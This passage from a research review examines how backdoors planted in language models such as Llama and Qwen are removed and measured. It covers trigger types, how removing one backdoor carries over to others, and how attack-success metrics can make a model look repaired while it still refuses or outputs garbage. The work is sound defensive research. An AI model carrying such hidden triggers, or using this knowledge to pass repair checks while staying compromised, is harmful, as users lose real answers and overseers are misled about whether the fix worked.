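The sum runs over the components, and d is the average change in each. The closer a removal came to the changes that directly unlearning a backdoor would have made, the lower that backdoor's remaining ASR was. The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR averaged 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. The ASR typically stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold and then dropped sharply, much as an image backdoor fails only once its gain is too small to flip the prediction. The distance can help explain a repair's result afterwards, but a defender can't use it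 to confirm that a repair worked, because computing it requires the planted trigger.

Sharing between French and German is plausible for another reason. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads most involved in a language-switching trigger with the ten most involved in ordinary choice of language. About three to six heads were in both groups, depending on the model's size. If a backdoor reuses parts of the model that already handle language, training that changes those parts to remove another backdoor could well affect it.

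Nearly all the triggers in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* were strings of three rare words, so the models may have partly learned to ignore strings of that kind. The one exception was a row of ten owl emojis, used for the positive-text backdoor. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji-triggered one, though carry-over between these two backdoors wasn't strong to begin with. The results from Iwahana and colleagues are more reassuring, since a dummy word also removed triggers based on style and sentence structure.

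### Counting bad answers

A classifier either chooses the target class or doesn't, but a language model can produce half of the bad output, a paraphrase of it, or something else that is useless. The attack success rate (ASR) depends on which of these the evaluator counts as a success.

Suppose a backdoor makes a model answer every triggered prompt with "I am sorry. I can not help with that." If the ASR counts only this exact wording, a model that writes "We are sorry" after repair appears fixed, although the user still gets no answer. In Llama 2 7B, switching off the 32 attention heads most involved in such a backdoor lowered this ASR from nearly 100% to 65%, but about 99% of the answers were still refusals.

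A stricter measure asks how many good answers the repair brings back:

1 − (share of good answers after repair) ÷ (share expected without the backdoor)

Subtracting a "backdoor direction" from one layer of the same model cut the exact-sentence ASR by 95%. But only 30.5% of the answers to triggered prompts were then good, compared with an expected 65.6%, which leaves an attack success of 54% on the stricter measure. In Qwen2.5 7B, the reduction was 75% on the exact-sentence measure but only 28% on the stricter one. The choice of measure also affects which layer seems best to change. In Llama 2, layer 20 was best by the exact-sentence count, but changing layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

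Neither of these repairs fine-tunes the model on correct answers, so the error may be smaller for methods that do. SANDE, for example, trains on complete correct answers, but its ASR counts only answers containing the insult, so a low ASR doesn't show that the rest of the answer is good.

Iwahana and colleagues do the opposite and count any answer without typical refusal phrases as a successful attack. Nonsense therefore counts as harmful compliance, and a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. They also measure helpfulness separately, which revealed the damage from BEEAR. Comparing answers to the same prompts with and without the planted trigger would be better still, because a repaired model should answer equally well in both cases.
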